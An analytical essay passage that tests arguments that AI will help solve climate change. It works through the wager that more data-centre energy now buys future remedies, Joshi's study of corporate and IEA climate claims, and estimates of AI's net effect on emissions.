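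The half gigatonne is on the high side. It is about what 1,250 terawatt-hours of gas-fired electricity would emit, and the IEA expects all data centres to use less than that in 2030. A smaller figure would make the bet more favourable, although a smaller build-out would presumably also bring forward fewer discoveries. Emitting 12.5 Gt, around four months of the world's present emissions, would warm the planet by about six thousandths of a degree, so AI companies could lose the bet without causing a catastrophe. Winning it as described would also fall far short of solving climate change, which would take cuts about twenty times larger than 2 Gt a year.

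Gordon compares Huang's promises to the early climate models of the economist William Nordhaus, which gave much less weight to future damage than to present costs and assumed that a "backstop technology" would one day replace all fossil fuels. The comparison holds for the backstop. But discounting weakens Huang's wager if one counts only emissions, because the extra emissions come first and the savings come later. If later tonnes count for 3% less each year, the 42% in the first row rises to 49%. Discounting helps Huang only if one also counts the money that AI makes in the meantime, which is no longer an argument about saving the climate.

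An average also does not show who bears the loss. At even odds, the original numbers give an average gain of 2.5 Gt, but half the time the world ends up with 12.5 Gt more than it would have had. In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the cognitive scientist Marcus objects that a few billionaires should not place such a bet for everybody, and asks for independent scientists to assess the odds first. His request is modest and compatible with Schmidt's argument.

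### Would AI find the remedies?

Gordon concedes that supporters can't be expected to describe an invention before anyone has made it, and asks whether a dog could fathom the existence of antibiotics. This is a fair defence of Huang's vagueness, but it doesn't help us estimate p. If nobody can say what the remedy is, it is hard to say whether the chance of finding it is 10% or 60%.

AI's record in research is a better guide, and it has improved very quickly. Marcus wrote that chatbots could not reason reliably about river-crossing puzzles and that none of the promised breakthroughs had materialised. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported. Dotson's May 2026 description of language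 models as productivity tools rather than sources of breakthroughs is also out of date. Anyone who based a low p on AI's weak reasoning should now raise it.

How much hope to place in AI solving climate change depends on how much a climate remedy resembles a mathematical proof, which can be found by reasoning alone. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei lists five limits on the returns to intelligence. Experiments and machines in the outside world run at their own speed. Researchers may lack data. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict well. People impose constraints through laws and through habits they don't want to change. Physical laws make some things impossible.

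The first, second and fourth of these limits mostly don't apply to mathematics. A proof needs no laboratory or planning permit, and the volunteers who maintain Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified Alpöge's proof the day after its release. A battery chemist, by contrast, has to make the material, charge and discharge it thousands of times, and then find out whether a factory can produce it cheaply. Fusion researchers have to build very large machines. The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI can reason at the highest level, but weaker evidence of how quickly that reasoning can lead to working hardware.

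Amodei expects AI to get around many of these limits over time, but not all of them, for instance by designing better experiments. His list is more useful because he has high hopes for what AI can do about the climate, and he didn't write it to lower expectations of the technology.

His fifth limit deserves more attention, because a better researcher may discover that the hoped-for answer does not exist. Many computer scientists expected that the best method for multiplying large n-by-n tables of numbers would take about n² steps. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no method can reach 2. The proof was a major achievement for AI, but it ruled out the faster method some people had been counting on. AI research could likewise show that the perfect battery is impossible.

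### Would the remedies arrive in time?

The best defence of this premise is that climate change has no single deadline, so a late remedy still helps, though less than an early one. In the invented example, the wager could still be worthwhile if the cuts started after year 15, provided that the chance of success was above 63%. After about year 19, too little of the 25 years would be left. A longer horizon would give the remedy more time and lower the required probability towards 25%, but never below it. That limit is the ratio of the half gigatonne added each year to the 2 Gt saved.

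Even if AI later helps solve climate change, using more energy now makes the problem worse for a while. By the end of year 10, the world has emitted an extra 5 Gt, and after that the remedy reduces the excess by 1.5 Gt a year. It takes 13 years and four months from the start for total emissions to return to what they would otherwise have been. The later reductions don't undo the harm the extra heat causes before then.

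Dotson makes the general point with two curves for American emissions. In one, the country starts cutting immediately and reaches zero in 2050. In the other, it waits until AI or something else makes cutting easy, then cuts sharply. Waiting leads to more than four times as much carbon dioxide. He calls the scenarios stylised, and the ratio depends heavily on how he drew them. If emissions fall in a straight line from 2024 to zero in 2050, they total 13 years' worth at the 2024 level. Waiting ten years at that level and then cutting at the same pace brings the total to 23 years' worth, about 1.8 times as much. To reach four times, the wait would have to last 39 years, or the early cuts in the first curve would have to be much steeper than a straight line. Waiting does increase total emissions, but his figure is too high to use against someone who expects AI to deliver within a decade.

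Using more energy now in the hope that AI helps later is also slightly different from waiting to cut emissions. A country could let data centres burn gas while cutting emissions everywhere else, and nothing Huang said rules this out. Dotson's curves apply to people who treat AI as a reason to put off other cuts. Huang could be read that way, because he tells listeners who want a sustainable future to lean into AI and doesn't mention anything else they might do.

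AI companies may decide to go more slowly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), responded warmly in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but saw drawbacks in the measure Pachocki suggested. Both are worried about losing control of AI, and neither was writing about the climate. But if the companies agree to pause at certain points, extra electricity will not make AI solve climate change any sooner during the pauses, and the gas plants will already be running.

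### Would anyone deploy them?

Schmidt's first premise weakens his argument, because a world that is not organised to meet its climate targets may not be organised to install whatever AI invents. The town, similarly, needed its council to connect the desalination plant.

A good answer to this is that some technologies need very little organisation. If a machine is cheap enough, people buy it without a treaty. Dotson himself says that falling costs have made renewable energy one of the fastest-growing energy sources in the world. An AI that halved the price of batteries would give even people who don't care about the climate a reason to buy them.

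Low prices alone have not been enough to replace fossil fuels. According to Transition Times' *TS#1* (2026), a summary of an interview with McKibben, solar and wind power became cheaper than fossil fuels about five years ago, and the remaining obstacles are the fossil fuel industry's money and influence. This campaigner's account is a little too simple. A steelworks needs power at night, when solar panels produce none, and wires, storage and backup all cost money. Still, making panels cheaper would not overcome the industry's existing efforts to block them.

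Climate remedies differ greatly in how much political agreement they need. Hassabis's perfect battery would need almost none, because people would want to buy it. Lab-grown meat might also sell if it were cheap and tasted good, though farmers would probably lobby against it. Carbon removal would need far more agreement, because whoever pays for it gets almost none of the benefit. Gordon observes that in recent climate models, carbon removal grows a thousandfold within two or three decades, even though nobody makes money by deploying it. If AI solved the chemistry, governments would still have much the same argument about who should pay. The cooling particles that Andrew Ng hopes AI can help scientists understand would need the most agreement, because any country that released them would affect every other country's weather.

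Nuclear power shows how far deployment can lag behind invention. Dotson cites the Manhattan Project, which had a reactor working three years after the discovery of fission, as proof of what a committed government can do. The project is better evidence of fast invention than of fast deployment, since more than 80 years later reactors supply around a tenth of the world's electricity. Amodei cites nuclear power as an example of a technology that works well but has had much less effect than it could have because of regulation and misplaced fears.

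Dotson says "We already have the technology to solve climate change!" This is close to true for most electricity and most cars, but less true for steel, long-distance aviation and storing energy for weeks. In the 2023 update of its route to net zero emissions, the IEA estimated that about 35% of the reductions needed in 2050 would come from technologies not yet on the market, down from almost half two years earlier. AI could be very useful for developing those technologies, and it might make the rest cheaper. But most of the work is building things that people already know how to build. Solar, fission and hydro, which make up most of Huang's own list, have been on sale for decades.

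Cutting emissions takes money and grid capacity, which are harder for AI to supply than new technology. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) calls investment in data centres a massive misdirection of capital that could have gone into the move away from fossil fuels. That assumes investors would otherwise have put the money into clean energy, which is doubtful. The competition for electricity is clearer. Data centres were the fastest-growing source of US energy demand in 2024, according to Dotson, and when a new solar farm supplies a data centre, its electricity isn't available to replace coal power.

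New Labor Forum also points out that utilities are building gas plants to meet forecasts of AI demand that may prove too high, and argues that each plant is "one too many" for the climate even if it ends up underused. This overstates the damage, because an idle plant burns no gas. But once a company has paid for a plant, it has a strong incentive to find other customers for it, and cheap gas power would then compete with any clean technology AI had helped invent. The country would bear some of the harm of the energy buildout without getting any extra AI from it.

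### Does the remedy need this much computing?

Even if AI finds a remedy and governments and buyers adopt it, the argument holds only if finding it requires data centres on the planned scale. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic published figures in December 2026 showing that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

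A rough calculation shows how much electricity this would take. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second when it runs at 40% of its peak speed. It would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, or four months if 25,000 chips shared the work. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and the cooling, the run would use about 0.1 terawatt-hours. All data centres together used almost 5,000 times as much in 2025. If one such model could find the perfect battery, the electricity used to train it would hardly matter to the climate, and a clean grid could easily supply it.

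Supporters of large-scale building have several replies. "Most" does not mean all, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. Training is also only part of the electricity use, since answering users' requests takes electricity every day. Researchers find better algorithms by running very large numbers of experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in the whole of 2023. A company that needed only clever algorithms would not spend this much, although much of the money pays for serving customers rather than for research.

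Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that makes it possible to estimate what a constraint would cost. In it, the speed of progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Halving computing power while keeping labour constant slows progress to about 73% of its previous speed, so progress that would have taken ten years takes about 13 years and eight months. In the invented example, if AI is certain to succeed, that delay of three years and eight months means losing just over 7 Gt of emissions cuts. The constraint avoids 12.5 Gt, so using more energy now would lead to higher emissions overall.

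But AI now does a growing share of the research, and it runs on the same chips. If halving the computing power also halves the labour, progress slows to half speed and the remedy arrives ten years late. That delay adds 20 Gt of emissions, so using more energy now lowers expected emissions if the chance of success is above 63%. The formula describes progress in AI software, and neither version includes the years needed to test a battery or get a permit for a power line. Adding those years to both paths would leave less of the 25-year period in which a faster discovery could reduce emissions.

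## Which kinds of AI the climate claims describe

Huang and Schmidt are counting on remedies that nobody has invented yet. Most other claims about AI and the climate describe systems already in use, such as programs that forecast wind power. Critics object that these benefits come from narrow machine learning, while generative AI uses most of the electricity and creates the new demand for power, yet people call both "AI". Philosophers call this equivocation, meaning that an argument looks sound only because a word changes meaning partway through.

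The journalist Karen Hao compares the word "AI" to "transportation", which could mean a bicycle or a rocket. By this analogy, the benefits of the bicycle do not justify building the rocket. David Rolnick, a researcher who published a long catalogue of climate uses for machine learning in 2019, is tired of hearing that AI uses a lot of energy but also helps the climate. He wrote that the AI that helps is generally very different from the AI that uses the energy, and added, "We can have the former without the latter." Rolnick co-founded an organisation that promotes machine learning for climate work, so his objection is unlikely to come from hostility to the technology. Joshi quotes both Hao and Rolnick.

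Critics object to using the climate benefits of AI as a whole to defend generative AI, and a hypothetical example shows why that argument fails. Suppose narrow systems emit 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and save 100 million, while generative systems emit 45 million and save nothing. AI as a whole then saves a net 50 million tonnes, so it is true that AI is good for the climate. But the narrow systems alone would save a net 95 million, so generative AI reduces the benefit by 45 million tonnes.

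The defence would work if nobody could have the wind forecasts without the chatbots. Rolnick's catalogue is some evidence that the forecasts don't depend on chatbots, because it appeared three years before ChatGPT.

The critics are mostly right about energy, though "most of the new demand" may be slightly too strong. Joshi cites scenarios from Schneider Electric, which sells equipment to data centres, in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030, and so accounts for most of AI's demand. But data centres also store files and stream video. In 2025 the IEA attributed only about half of their expected growth in electricity use to the servers most associated with AI, though it warned that this could be an underestimate.

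Newer figures suggest a similar share. If AI-focused centres used 15 to 20% of data centres' electricity in 2024, their 50% growth accounts for 44 to 59% of the 17% rise in data centres' electricity use in 2025. Overall electricity demand grew by only 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Google, Microsoft and Meta could replace such guesses with data. Joshi writes that all three have named AI as a main cause of their rising energy use, but none publishes how much of that energy goes to AI.

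### What Joshi counted

Joshi also tested the other half of the charge, that the benefits come from narrow systems. In September and October 2025 he listed the claims in eight prominent sources that an AI technology would lower greenhouse gas emissions. He included indirect effects, such as making nuclear power cheaper to develop. Two of the sources were chapters of the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, and one was a research article by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues. Four came from Microsoft: a 2023 "playbook", a web page, a sustainability report, and a comment piece in Nature by one of its senior staff. The last was Google's 2025 environmental report.

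He found 154 claims and sorted them by kind of AI.

| Kind of AI | Joshi's example | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Better wind forecasts | Traditional |
| Computer vision | Spotting regrowth of vegetation in satellite images | Traditional |
| Physical | Automated laboratories that make materials for solar panels | Traditional |
| Narrow generative | A chatbot trained only on the reports of the UN's climate panel | Traditional |
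| Unclear | None given | Traditional |
| Consumer generative | A general-purpose chatbot | Generative |

"Traditional" AI accounted for 150 claims, or 97%. The other four, all from Microsoft's playbook, concerned consumer generative tools. The two that Joshi quotes hardly touch on emissions. One is that generative AI helps people digest the information they need for sustainability work, and the other is that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, helps developers write code up to 55% faster. He found no case in which a tool such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to a verifiable and substantial cut in emissions.

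Joshi also recorded the strongest evidence cited for each claim. This was published academic work for 26% of the claims, corporate material for 29%, and news media, campaign groups, other institutions or unpublished papers for 8%. The sources cited no evidence for the remaining 36%.

Some of the citations were very poor. The citation for the IEA's estimate that AI tools could avoid up to half of construction waste leads to a cost-estimating company's website, which offers no primary evidence for the estimate. The citation for the agency's claim that AI cut fuel use by 5% at the cruise line Carnival leads to a site called Sailor Speaks, which names no human authors. Joshi had earlier traced Google's claim that AI could cut world emissions by 5 to 10% to a consultancy's blog post.

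Google's 2025 report added up the emissions that five of its products had helped other people avoid: Google Earth Pro, a solar mapping service, Nest thermostats, fuel-efficient driving routes, and a tool for timing traffic lights. None of these is a chatbot, which supports the finding about kinds of AI. Google also sells a chatbot, Gemini, and would presumably have included it if there were savings to report. Google (2026) has since extended the list to nine products.

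### How much the count can support

Joshi's "traditional" AI is broader than narrow machine learning. It includes the chatbot limited to the climate panel's reports, although developers usually build such chatbots on a general language model because the reports contain far too little text to train a computer to write. It also includes 17 claims that he marked "unclear", reasoning that the only doubt was which kind of traditional AI they described. Without those 17, the traditional share falls from 97% to 86%. Removing the narrow generative claims would lower it further, but he does not give their number. Still, more than 70 claims would have to be reclassified as generative before generative AI had the majority.

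A bigger limitation is that he counted claims without weighting them by the size of the benefit. A saving at one cruise line counts as much as a saving across a country's power stations, so 97% of the claims may not account for 97% of the benefit. The eight sources also come from only four groups of authors, and half of the sources are Microsoft's. He chose them for their prominence, which makes sense for a study of public argument but not for a survey of everything AI can do.

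The method section and appendices mention no second coder and give no measure of how often another reader would have sorted the claims the same way, but Joshi has published the full list of claims, so anyone can redo the coding. Desmarais (2026) asked OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and the IEA for statements on how they cite climate estimates, but the article, *AI greenwashing*, contains no replies from them.

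The result suits the campaign groups that commissioned and supported the study. On the other side, the IEA's report also had reviewers with a stake in the subject, including, according to Joshi, people from Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft.

Stand.earth's press release, *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), is less precise than the study. It calls 74% of the claims "unproven", but that figure is the share of claims that don't cite published academic work. A shipping company that metered its fuel before and after installing a program could have excellent evidence without a journal article, while a journal article may report only a simulation. Joshi himself writes that many of the examples cite published work and include measured real-world reductions.

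The finding about chatbots also became broader when DeSmog's *Big Tech Accused of AI 'Greenwashing'* (2026) quoted it without the word "consumer". It then covered all generative systems, including the ones Joshi had counted as traditional.

Joshi also overreaches when he calls the defence of AI's growth as a net climate benefit "utterly implausible". His count can't establish that, and he did not examine the models that the IEA and Stern's group use to estimate AI's total effect. His argument that weak examples cast doubt on any model built from them is fair. But in the invented example, AI had a large net benefit even though all of it came from narrow systems. The study supports fairly well the more modest conclusion that such a benefit can't be used to excuse the generative systems.

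### Is it greenwashing?

Joshi defines greenwashing as "unclear or not well-substantiated environmental claims" that consumers face, a definition he takes from a proposed European Union law, the Green Claims Directive. A familiar example is a company that buys renewable energy certificates while its buildings run on fossil power. He thinks vagueness about which kind of AI a claim describes is a new form of greenwashing, and compares it to a private jet maker that calls its products "transport" and takes credit for bicycles.

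Some of the claims do fit the definition of greenwashing. Google's 5 to 10% figure had little evidence behind it and referred to AI in general. But Joshi could tell which kind of system the source meant in 137 of the 154 individual claims. The vagueness arises when someone adds the examples together and concludes that "AI" will more than make up for its emissions. The IEA doesn't fit the definition neatly, because it sells no AI and writes mainly for governments. Citing Sailor Speaks was careless, but "greenwashing" seems the wrong word for it.

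The definition does not require an intention to deceive. But AlgorithmWatch, a digital-rights group, alleged intent in its summary of Joshi's study, writing that general claims about AI's sustainability "deliberately" obscure the harm done by generative systems. Counting kinds of AI and kinds of evidence cannot establish intent.

Scholars disagree about whether to call technology companies' climate claims greenwashing. Le Goff (2025), in *Not greenwashing, but still…*, examined the big technology companies' 2025 sustainability reports and, as the title suggests, did not go as far as calling them greenwashing. Le Goff still sees blind spots, such as the extra emissions when AI speeds up polluting activities. Riemens (2025), in *Greenwashing Silicon Valley*, studied how technology companies presented themselves on climate between 2019 and 2024, including Microsoft's AI projects, and sees the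 material as a way to make their business model look legitimate.

Both could be right, since a company can publish accurate figures in a report that also makes its growth look more acceptable than it is. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use, water use and emissions all reached record levels in 2025. The numbers came from Google's own environmental report, which suggests that the company was not trying to hide its footprint.

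### General-purpose models that do scientific work

Joshi finished coding in October 2025, and the distinction between helpful narrow systems and energy-intensive general ones has become less clear since then. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described how the company's general-purpose models design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists had mostly used specialised programs for this. For one target, the model proposed how the target and the designed protein might interact, then wrote and ran code to look for shapes and building blocks that would support the contact.

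*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the first experiment GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to stick to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised program, reported a 19% success rate, but the two figures come from separate experiments and are only roughly comparable.

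The models did better in a second experiment, where they rewrote parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (very small antibodies), 128 bound, and 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of medical antibodies still bound the target. On a computer benchmark for building proteins around a given feature, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

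General-purpose models that do scientific work are a problem for Joshi's categories. He counts narrow generative AI as traditional, and one of his examples is a program that produces chemical structures from a narrow dataset. GPT-6 now does much the same job, but it is also the kind of model people use as a chatbot. A future count that sorted claims by system would have to put some scientific work in the same category as homework help and video generation.

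Such a model can clearly help with research, which could include climate work. Protein designers might use it to look for enzymes that capture carbon dioxide or break down plastic. That is harder than what OpenAI tested, because an enzyme has to speed up a reaction as well as hold on to a molecule, and it has to survive in a factory. The general model also wasn't necessary for the first experiment, since a specialised program already existed and seems to have had a better hit rate. Rolnick's remark about having one without the other still holds for that task, though the benchmark result suggests that it may not hold for long.

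OpenAI's results do not show that a general-purpose model has cut emissions. The company reported binding in a laboratory, and at least one of its targets was a receptor in the human immune system. Joshi's finding that nobody had documented a substantial cut from these systems therefore still holds. Part of the reason may be that a useful enzyme discovered this year would take years to reach a factory. This explanation is weaker for office tools like Copilot, which companies have used for several years.

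Even a model that cut emissions would not need every data centre that companies plan to build. Suppose a simple text answer takes one watt-hour, which is probably an overestimate, and a long scientific task takes a thousand times as much. A million such tasks a day would use about 0.37 terawatt-hours a year, less than a thousandth of what data centres used in 2025. A small share of existing data centres could therefore meet the demand from chemists and battery researchers.

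Supporters of the build-out can reasonably reply that OpenAI had to train GPT-6 before the model could design anything, and that chatbot subscriptions help to pay for the training. Hao's comparison of the bicycle and the rocket breaks down here, because the same model now serves both scientists and consumers. It still applies to the daily running of the models, since a company can serve chemists without also generating videos for everyone else. If the videos pay for the next model, giving them up would hold back scientific work, and critics who want the science without the videos should say who would fund the training instead. Governments are an obvious candidate, as they already pay for particle accelerators and space telescopes. The need for revenue also doesn't explain why the electricity has to come from gas.

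More computing would do little about the obstacles that energy companies report. In an IEA survey described in Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, they named a lack of digital skills, fragmented data systems, cybersecurity concerns and weak policy support. Only 10% of the world's electricity consumption falls under open-data policies. A bigger model would not much help a grid operator whose records are spread across many incompatible systems, although a good coding agent might help to organize them.

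## Estimates of AI's net effect on emissions

Joshi's count of climate claims could not show whether AI as a whole raises or lowers emissions. A net estimate has to compare the emissions from building and running data centres and making their chips and servers with the emissions that AI helps people avoid.

Estimates of AI's net effect on emissions often leave out rebound, the extra use that follows when a technology makes something cheaper. For example, if route-planning software cuts a delivery firm's fuel use per trip by 10%, but lower costs lead the firm to make 4% more trips, its total fuel use falls by only 6.4%. If it makes 12% more trips, it burns slightly more fuel than before. Estimates leave out enabled emissions even more often. These are the extra emissions that arise because AI makes fossil fuels cheaper to find or extract.

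Estimates also need to compare each entry with what would have happened without AI. If an engineer would have retuned a building's heating next year anyway, AI that does it now accounts for one year's savings. The same applies to harms, since an oil company might have drilled some of its wells without AI.

### What data centres emit

The IEA's *AI and climate change*, from April 2025, put emissions from data centres' electricity use at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. That figure covers all data centre work, including work unrelated to AI, but excludes backup generators and hardware manufacturing. A year later the IEA projected around 350 million tonnes for 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions.

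The agency's newest figures come from its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2030, up from 950 in its April projection. The new figure matches the doubling in the headline of Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). If the 70% rise in emissions and the doubling of electricity use both start from 2025, each kilowatt-hour would cause nearly a fifth less carbon dioxide in 2030 than in 2025.

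AI's share is smaller and less certain. Joshi cites the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao's estimate of 33 to 80 million tonnes in 2025.

These numbers are small next to the world total, but the IEA expected data centres to be one of the few sectors, along with road transport and aviation, whose emissions would rise until 2030. In the United States, data centres accounted for around half of the growth in electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

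Estimates also depend on which power stations serve the new demand. If a data centre uses one terawatt-hour a year on a grid that emits an average of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the average gives annual emissions of 0.4 million tonnes. If the extra demand keeps a coal plant open that would otherwise have closed, the true figure is about 0.95 million tonnes. If the data centre's owner pays for a wind farm that nobody else would have built, it is close to zero. Joshi lists delayed closures and new gas plants among the effects of the boom, and a grid average does not capture these well.

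He also quotes a forecast by Bloomberg New Energy Finance that data-centre growth will raise the power sector's emissions by 10% over a decade. That seems too high, because 10% would be about 1.5 Gt, and data centres would emit only about 1 Gt even if coal supplied all 1,000 terawatt-hours.

### Where the 5 to 10% came from

Joshi traced Google's claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% to a 2021 blog post by Boston Consulting Group. Its consultants had extrapolated the figure from their "experience with clients". Google's representatives said AI could achieve the cut, roughly what the European Union emits, by 2030. The claim spread to Fortune, published papers and Google's own talks. Google repeated it in an April 2025 policy roadmap for the EU.

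Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) share Joshi's doubts. In *Green and intelligent*, they cite a 2023 report by BCG and Google that gives the same percentages, equivalent to 2.6 to 5.3 Gt a year. They point out that the report was not peer reviewed, does not fully disclose its methods and comes from companies that sell AI. They make the same criticism of a PwC and Microsoft study, which estimated 1.5 to 4%.

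Companies that hire consultants to cut their emissions are a poor sample of the world's emitters. They probably have better records and easier cuts to make than most, and much of the world's greenhouse gas comes from places consultants seldom visit, such as small cattle farms and old coal plants. The figure may still prove roughly right, but not by 2030 unless adoption speeds up enormously.

### Who gets the credit for a solar panel?

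Google's solar mapping tool estimates how much sun falls on a roof, which helps people decide whether to install panels. Google credits the tool with avoiding 6 million tonnes of emissions, 6,000 times the roughly 1,000 tonnes emitted by running it. Google reaches that total by counting all the emissions the panels avoided, which is right only if none of the tool's users would have bought panels without it.

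Some buyers would surely have bought panels without the map. If it persuaded one in ten of them, it accounts for 600,000 tonnes of avoided emissions. If it persuaded nobody but led everyone to buy six months sooner, the figure falls to 120,000 tonnes, because six months is 2% of a panel's life of about 25 years.

The tool still reduces emissions overall, since it offsets the emissions from running it if just one buyer in 6,000 bought panels because of it. The problem arises when a company adds up such credits and subtracts them from its whole footprint. If that footprint were 5 million tonnes, the company would appear to do more good than harm with the full 6 million in credit, but not with 120,000 tonnes. The panel maker, the installer, the bank and the government that paid a subsidy could also each claim the same 6 million tonnes, which would bring the total claimed, including Google's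 share, to 30 million.

Google could measure the map's effect by releasing new versions in some towns, holding them back in similar ones for a year, and then comparing how many people install solar panels.

### The IEA's scenario

In 2025 the IEA estimated that emissions would fall by 1.4 Gt in 2035 if existing AI applications spread widely through industry, transport and buildings, a scenario it calls the "Widespread Adoption Case". Better routes and driving, for instance, save 5 to 10% of a vehicle's fuel, and better control of heating and cooling saves around 10% of a building's energy. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that existing AI solutions could cut energy-related emissions by about 5%.

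The cut would be about four times data centres' emissions in the agency's central projection, and three times their emissions if data centres grow much faster. The agency counted no breakthroughs, which makes the estimate cautious in one respect.

The IEA's estimate optimistically assumes that companies will adopt AI tools widely. The agency itself warned that there was "currently no momentum" to ensure this, and that the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. One reason is the shortage of skills and usable data that energy companies report.

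The agency also wrote that rebound effects could cancel the savings, for example if people switched from buses to self-driving cars. Joshi quotes a video presentation of the same report in which the speaker seems more confident, saying that under the right conditions the potential savings far outweigh data centres' emissions, even with rebound.

In 2026 the agency looked at a broader kind of rebound. If AI makes the economy grow faster, people will buy more of everything, including energy. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. It expects energy use to grow less than the economy, because most of the growth would be in office work in rich countries. Well-documented uses of AI could meanwhile save over 13 exajoules, or 3% of final energy consumption, if companies overcome the barriers. (An exajoule is about 278 terawatt-hours.)

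In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the agency, Kauf (2026) compared the savings, the growth effect and data centres' own demand. If the percentages refer to roughly the same total, growth would add between 4 and 17 exajoules, and data centres would use another 3.4 in 2030. Subtracting both from the 13 exajoules of savings gives a range from a net saving of about 5 exajoules to a net increase of about 8.

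Using more energy does not necessarily raise emissions, and people presumably gain something from the growth. The agency also says that energy policy and technology will affect demand far more than an AI boom. But anyone who quotes the 3% saving should also quote the 1 to 4% figure, because both come from the same report.

### Stern's larger estimate

Stern and colleagues reached a higher figure by counting different things. They work at the London School of Economics and at Systemiq, a climate-focused investment and consulting firm. They studied three sectors that cause nearly half of the world's emissions, and estimated how much AI could speed up the shift to clean alternatives in each by 2035.

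They assumed that new products spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the market fills. A product's place on the curve depends on whether it is affordable, attractive and easy to get. They rated each of these on a five-step scale from dark red to dark green, which allows 125 combinations, and matched every combination to a market share. They then judged which ratings AI would improve. A better-tasting meat substitute, for example, gets a higher rating for attractiveness, which moves it up the curve.

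| Sector | What AI contributes | Cut in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Up to 20% more output from solar and wind plants, through better forecasts and grid management | 1.8 Gt |
| Meat and dairy | Tastier and cheaper substitutes | 0.9–3.0 Gt |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Fuller shared vehicles, cheaper batteries, better-placed chargers | 0.5–0.6 Gt |
| Total | | 3.2–5.4 Gt |

The paper compares these savings with emissions of 0.4 to 1.6 Gt from all the world's data centres. Even with the smallest savings and the highest data-centre emissions, the net cut is 1.6 Gt, and the paper calls the case for using AI in the climate transition "not only strong but imperative". The upper figure for data centres is probably too high, since the paper notes that its middle scenario is above the IEA's projections.

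Almost all of the spread in the total comes from food. At the top of the range, meat substitutes reach 27 to 50% of the market in 2035, compared with 8 to 14% without the extra help from AI, which is a large increase for nine years. Even without any savings from food, the total is 2.3 to 2.4 Gt, more than the highest estimate for data centres.

The power estimate matters more. Better forecasts help mainly by letting grid operators switch off fewer turbines and keep fewer gas plants on standby. For this alone to raise output by 20%, about a sixth of the available power would have to be going to waste beforehand, which is more than most grids waste today. Waste does grow as countries add solar panels, and AI could also prevent breakdowns and find better sites, so the gain is possible. If it were only half as large and the food savings never came, the cut in emissions would be about 1.4 Gt,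 less than the highest estimate of data-centre emissions.

Stern and colleagues clearly state that they left out rebound and, with it, any effect of AI on "emission-intensive activities". They also left out some likely benefits, such as faster investment and better climate policy. Scientific American's *AI Could Be Harnessed to Cut More Emissions Than It Creates* reported both kinds of omission and included a comment from Stern's co-author Roberta Pierfederici that governments must manage the downsides.

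Stern and colleagues have not made their data public, citing "reasons of sensitivity". This is slightly awkward because their paper faults BCG and Google for incomplete disclosure, although it was peer reviewed and explains its method in an annex. Stern had already praised AI's potential to drive the transition to net zero in *Green and intelligent* (2024), a guest post on Google's website. The post shows that he held this view before the paper appeared, but not that Google influenced it.

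The authors estimate that by 2035 AI would bring the three sectors 36% closer to an ambitious path for cutting emissions. (Joshi misdescribes this as a 36% reduction in global emissions.) Nearly two thirds of the gap would remain, so even on the most favourable estimate here, AI would help but be far from sufficient to stop climate change. The estimate also gives no reason to build more data centres, because the authors calculated the savings separately from the growth of computing. On their figures, the smallest build-out gives the best net result.

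### AI that finds oil

Will and Holly Alpine set out to estimate part of what Stern and colleagues had left out. They had worked on sustainability and responsible AI at Microsoft but resigned in 2024 over its work for oil and gas companies. They then founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign. *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (Atkin, 2026) gives an example of the work they object to, a partnership announced in 2019 that Microsoft and ExxonMobil said could raise Exxon's output by as much as 50,000 barrels a day.

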